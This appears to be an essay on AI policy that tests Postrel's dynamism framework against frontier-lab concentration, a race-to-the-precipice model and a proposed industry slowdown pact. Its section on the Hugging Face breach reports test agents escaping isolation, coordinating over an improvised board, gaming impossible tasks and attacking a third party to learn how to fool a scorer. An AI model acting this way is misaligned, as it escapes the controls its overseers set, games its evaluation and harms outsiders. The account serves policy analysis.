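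Trump's March 2026 plan to override state AI laws later gave the child-safety explanation some support. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, an opinion piece hostile to the technology industry, notes that the plan made some concessions on child safety and rising electricity prices. A politician who thought opponents wanted to freeze technology would have had little to gain from such concessions.

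The vote is also a poor test of Postrel's axis because a dynamist could have taken either side. Fifty different sets of rules might discourage small developers from trying anything new. But a moratorium would have stopped fifty legislatures from trying different rules and comparing the results, and Congress had no general AI law to replace the state rules. Andreessen Horowitz supported the moratorium in the name of innovation. Someone who admired Elinor Ostrom's work on the fishers of Alanya could have opposed it to let states keep experimenting with regulation.

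### Where the axis works

| Camp | Should AI advance? | Who should direct it? | What is the main failure? | Fit with Postrel's axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advocates | Yes, with a delay or halt at the frontier | Governments, companies or many local defenders | Permanent loss of control | Split |
| Accelerationists | As fast as possible | Markets, though e/acc sees a direction in physics | Slowing down | Dynamist methods, less open goals |
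| American Dynamism | Yes, with America ahead | Competing companies, with the state as customer | Losing to a rival country | Part dynamist, part technocratic |
| d/acc | Yes, defences first | Builders and donors, with a pause in reserve | Attackers or a central power becoming too strong | Mostly dynamist |
| Critics of present harms | For some uses | Workers, courts or the public | Injustice and concentrated power | Split |
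| Normal technology | As fast as people can adopt it | Users, industries and several regulators | Accidents, misuse and inequality | Mostly dynamist |

The axis is most useful when people roughly agree about the danger but disagree about who should handle it. It separates Narayanan and Kapoor from someone who wants a licensing board for ordinary AI models, and Buterin's defensive projects from a plan to put all frontier research in one laboratory. It also helps explain why Postrel's admirers may dislike a national AI strategy even when its authors call themselves dynamists.

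The framework does much worse with safety advocates and critics of present harms, because each camp is united by what it fears. Toner and MIRI share a fear but want very different remedies. Gebru's audits helped companies improve their products, but she also argues that companies should not build AGI. Putting either camp wholly on the stasist side would misdescribe many of its members.

A new forecast can also change people's positions even if their values stay the same. In 2025 Buterin still preferred decentralized power, but by then he thought AGI might be only three years away, with superintelligence perhaps three years after that. He then described a way to switch off nearly all the world's AI chips.

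## Is AI development by a few companies compatible with dynamism?

Accelerationists who cite Hayek or Postrel rely on an argument for many independent experiments. Doughnut sellers in California learned from hundreds of shops, none of which could stop a rival from opening next door. Only a handful of companies can build frontier AI, so defending their freedom to race does not necessarily defend dynamism.

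Postrel's chapter on rules offers a way to test whether a few companies are enough for dynamism. In Reason, she quotes the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, who thought of business investments as experiments. He described capitalism as a system in which many people decide what to invest in, gain a lot if they are right, lose heavily if they are wrong, and "lack the economic or political power" to stop others from proving them wrong. Frontier AI has too few experimenters to fit the first part of this description, but it could fit the rest if those few can fail and outsiders can overtake them.

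### How few, and how far ahead

There is no official count of frontier developers, but most accounts put four American companies at the front: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which many people still call xAI. Meta and several Chinese firms are not far behind.

Entering the field is extremely expensive. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77 percent more than in 2025. Not all of that is for AI, and some of it pays for data centres that other companies rent. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, ranked Elon Musk's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation. It draws about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor.

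Open-weight models follow the leading closed models within months, though estimates of the lag differ. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of about three months. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, and rarely more than a few months ahead of each other. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his proposals, reports both figures. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, so his estimate is also a rough guide to how far open-weight models lag. Neither estimate covers models that labs have built but not released.

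### Why a few might be enough

The leading AI company changes quickly. On an index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis, Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first place in early September 2026, and Anthropic was ahead by the end of the month. In November, Google claimed first place on Artificial Analysis's ranking of coding agents. Prices are also falling. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, Anthropic said that its small model Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, cost about 75 percent less to run than Haiku 4.5.

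Stout and Fruits (2025), in *AI, Entrepreneurialism, and the Next Technological Ecosystem*, accept that the fixed costs of computing and energy concentrate frontier training in a few firms. They think the market stays open anyway, because newcomers can adapt open models and sell products in thousands of niches. They write that a prototype that once cost tens of thousands of dollars now takes a small team a weekend.

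Their best comparison is the American telephone network. Until 1968, federal rules barred customers from attaching any device that AT&T hadn't supplied. The *Carterfone* decision then allowed any lawful device that didn't harm the network, so people could experiment with modems and answering machines even though AT&T still ran most of the network.

The comparison shows that experiments can flourish around a concentrated core. It gives less support to Stout and Fruits' preference for leaving the core alone, because a regulator had to overrule AT&T before outsiders could connect their devices, and the government later broke the company up. Stout and Fruits also say that a 1956 settlement, which made AT&T license its patents, helped start the semiconductor industry, though they warn against treating it as a general model. AI companies have mostly opened their models to outside builders by choice,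 so they can also withdraw that access.

### Why they might not be

A newcomer who builds on an open model can prove an AI company wrong about what customers want, but training a frontier model costs too much for a newcomer to easily prove the company wrong about how to train the next one. If all the leading labs share a mistaken idea about safety, there may be nobody outside them with the means to demonstrate a better one.

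The labs also share suppliers. Many depend on Nvidia's chips, and Anthropic sells Claude through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google therefore both competes with Anthropic and distributes its product. A company in that position can learn a lot about a rival's business, and a failure at one supplier could hurt several labs at once.

Governments add to the concentration. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Governments also help decide who can compete. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Amodei wants to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, stop Chinese developers from using foreign data centres remotely, and crack down on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). His security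 reasons may well be sound, but these measures would slow the companies that supply most of the strong open-weight models, and the usual defence of concentration depends on those models staying close behind the leading ones.

The most serious objection is that AI now speeds up its owner's research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. If a lab's unreleased model made its research 50 percent faster than its rivals', the lab would gain about six months on them every year, and they couldn't catch up by copying a model they had never seen. A company that pulled far enough ahead might acquire the means for the AI-enabled coups described earlier.

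So far no lab seems to have gained a lead that its rivals can't challenge, and each lab can use AI to speed up its own work. Accelerationists can fairly claim dynamist support for letting millions of people build with AI. Their claim is weaker when they defend a leading lab's freedom to turn a temporary lead into one that nobody can challenge.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Postrel's rules forbid experiments "insulated from the effects of failure", and an accident in July 2026 tested how exposed a frontier lab is to those effects.

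OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The agents were copies of these models working on separate tasks, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. OpenAI meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another, but they got around both restrictions.

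Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They had found a way to produce the expected answers without doing the work, but they believed an automated scorer would check their method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the effort gained them nothing.

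Warnings reached the right people late. In May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand how much the agents were communicating. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was affected. It discovered on 20 July that its agents were responsible. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

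This is a problem for a common Hayekian defence of the AI companies. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* argues that AI's errors "become visible instantly" and that customers punish them faster than any regulator could. That is often true when a chatbot gives bad answers. In July, however, no customer was using the agents, and the victim knew about the break-in before the company running the experiment did.

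OpenAI bore some of the consequences of its failure. It locked away the model mainly responsible, moved staff to safety work and paused part of its training, which it says caused significant cost and delay. But Hugging Face suffered first, and it had never agreed to take part in the experiment. Amodei, who competes with OpenAI, accepts that the economic damage was minimal and nobody was hurt, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he is even roughly right, no lab could promise to pay for the worst accident it might cause, so OpenAI would be largely insulated from a much bigger failure.

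The inquiry also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They looked mainly at one week of events, and their remit excluded the company's response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they wrote that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This was unusually open for a company in trouble, but Postrel wants rules to protect criticism. Critics who can investigate only if the company invites them have little protection, and audit laws could give them more.

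Some of the criticism reached competitors. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the accident had happened to it, and admitted that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents. The labs could learn from such incidents, as airlines learned from near misses, if they kept reporting them.

### Why more competitors can mean more danger

Accelerationists rarely use the safety argument for having few AI projects. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave it a mathematical form in *Racing to the Precipice*, the 2013 paper that Toner cites.

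In their model, several teams race to build the first superhuman AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winning team's AI works safely with a probability equal to the team's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

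The model also includes enmity, which measures how much teams hate to lose to one another. It ranges from 0, where a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as good as its own, to 1, where it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the maximum capability is 1 and no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its precautions is more likely to win, but its victory is more likely to end in disaster. The teams settle where none of them can gain by changing its safety level alone:

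safety = 1 / (number of teams × enmity), up to a maximum of 1

The chance of disaster is 1 minus this figure.

| Teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 60% |

With two teams, each wins half the time, so cutting precautions would spoil a victory it has a good chance of achieving. If there are ten teams, each has less to lose from a dangerous victory because it wins only a tenth of the time, but a small cut in safety still improves its chance of winning by just as much.

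Adding teams doesn't always increase the danger. In the last column, going from one team to four makes no difference because the teams don't much mind losing. If each team knows its own capability and enmity is very low, an extra team can slightly reduce the danger, because the winner is then likely to be more capable and a more capable team can take more precautions. At an enmity of 0.1, the average danger falls from about 39 percent with two teams to 37.5 percent with three, though it rises again with a fourth. But the race is usually more dangerous when teams know their own capabilities. At an enmity of 1, two teams with this knowledge face an average risk of 67 percent, compared with 50 percent without it.

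These percentages illustrate incentives and are not forecasts. The model has one race with one winner, so nobody learns from a small accident and does better next time. It also assumes that a team with no rivals takes every precaution, but OpenAI's trouble in July came partly from staff who didn't pass on what they knew, and a monopoly can have that problem too. The model also counts a safe AI as a success whatever its owner does with it.

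Jeremy Howard worries most about what the owners of powerful AI might do with it. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argued that an AI model, like a computer, is a general-purpose tool, so nobody can guarantee that every use of it will be safe. If a government restricted who could build or hold the strongest models, the companies and officials who kept full access would have great power over everyone else, who would get only limited products. The more powerful AI became, the larger this imbalance would be, and the harder people who wanted power would try to get full access. Howard would rather regulate harmful uses and let most people have the tools to defend themselves.

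The race model and Howard's argument are partly about different groups, since the model deals with the number of teams training frontier AI, while Howard cares about how many people can use and study the results. A society could have few trainers and many users, which is roughly what open-weight models provide today. This addresses some of Howard's concern, but a few companies still decide what everyone else receives and when.

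Howard's case is strongest against permanent control by one company or government. It is weaker where a single attack could do enormous damage, since defenders would have to succeed every time. It also doesn't address July's accident, in which agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable capabilities soon, so society may have to cope with both careless labs and malicious users.

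Lowering the enmity between teams might reduce the danger without reducing their number. In the table, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.25 eliminates the model's risk when there are four teams. Real companies can't simply reduce their rivalry at will, but they can try to agree on terms under which none of them would gain much by rushing.

### Safety pact or cartel?

In July 2026 senior employees of several leading labs signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. It asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development and acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, which is the pressure the race model predicts.

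Amodei took up the idea in his September essay. He proposed that labs let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, since he thought some forms of coordination would need legal help from government. He did not want to halt training. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones, but he argued that researchers could now learn a great deal in an extra year or two. A dynamist should find the chance to learn a better reason for delay than fear of change.

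His rivals endorsed the essay the same day, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. None of the replies, as the press reported them, included a date or a limit.

Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies. The plaintiffs claim that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to progress more slowly than they would have under competition (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

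The plaintiffs' distinction is close to Postrel's thinking. When one lab waits, the others' results help to show whether the wait was necessary, but that comparison is lost if all the labs move at the same pace. But a careful lab may lose the race to a careless one, and then its example won't matter much.

American antitrust officials doubt that the labs need special treatment. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, said the law already permits legitimate cooperation on safety. A 2014 policy, for example, already lets companies share technical warnings about cyberattacks. It covers news of a vulnerability much more clearly than it covers an agreement about when to release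 a model. A dynamist could make the same distinction, because shared warnings help everybody learn, while a shared timetable mostly stops companies from competing.

An effective cartel restricts what its members sell and raises prices. In the two months after Amodei's essay, Google released four Gemini 4 models, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of ChatGPT, and Anthropic sold a cheaper small model. These releases are equally good evidence against an effective cartel and against an effective slowdown.

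Companies mostly made their decisions to pause separately. OpenAI paused some training in August because of the Hugging Face breach, and the Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and that Amodei said a security incident was not the cause.

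On 30 November, Amodei asked for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a pace of development tied to progress on safety. OpenAI's leaders argued the same day for their own step-by-step limits on AI's intelligence, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of an Axios article.

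David Sacks, a co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would create rules that big companies can afford to follow and start-ups can't. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* likewise argued that the plan would protect Anthropic from newcomers. They have a point, since the GDPR's fixed costs were also hardest on small developers. Applying the plan's duties only to frontier developers would solve much of the problem, though it would still discourage a small company from becoming one.

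The proposed speed limit could have the opposite effect on competition. Amodei wants a lab to wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a powerful new model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait for its own models that advance the frontier. If the law also covered only such models, it would restrain the leader while others caught up. It would also make it harder for a lab to turn a private research advantage into a permanent lead. An incumbent trying to shut out competitors would be unlikely to propose this rule on its own, though it might accept the rule as part of a package that also weakened Chinese competitors.

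InfoCom also reports that companies would remain liable for the harm they cause even if they complied with the new rules, and that states could adopt stricter rules than the federal minimum. A dynamist should welcome both provisions, because compliance would not protect companies from failure and there would still be some different rules to compare.

Amodei also has a more competitive remedy, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies usually become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have told them this. This is the kind of feedback Postrel values, but it works best for practices that recruits can see, and few recruits could have known how OpenAI monitored its internal tests. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier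 Essay*, adds that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to lead on safety, which makes its rivals race as well. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Neither side has shown that it can solve the problem without government. A start-up founder quoted in Freedom Bunker complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could stop it. An agreement among a few chief executives has the same weakness and fewer safeguards, because outsiders can't vote on it, appeal against it or easily learn its terms. A law would at least be open to public criticism and court challenges, and it would bind companies that refused to join the agreement.
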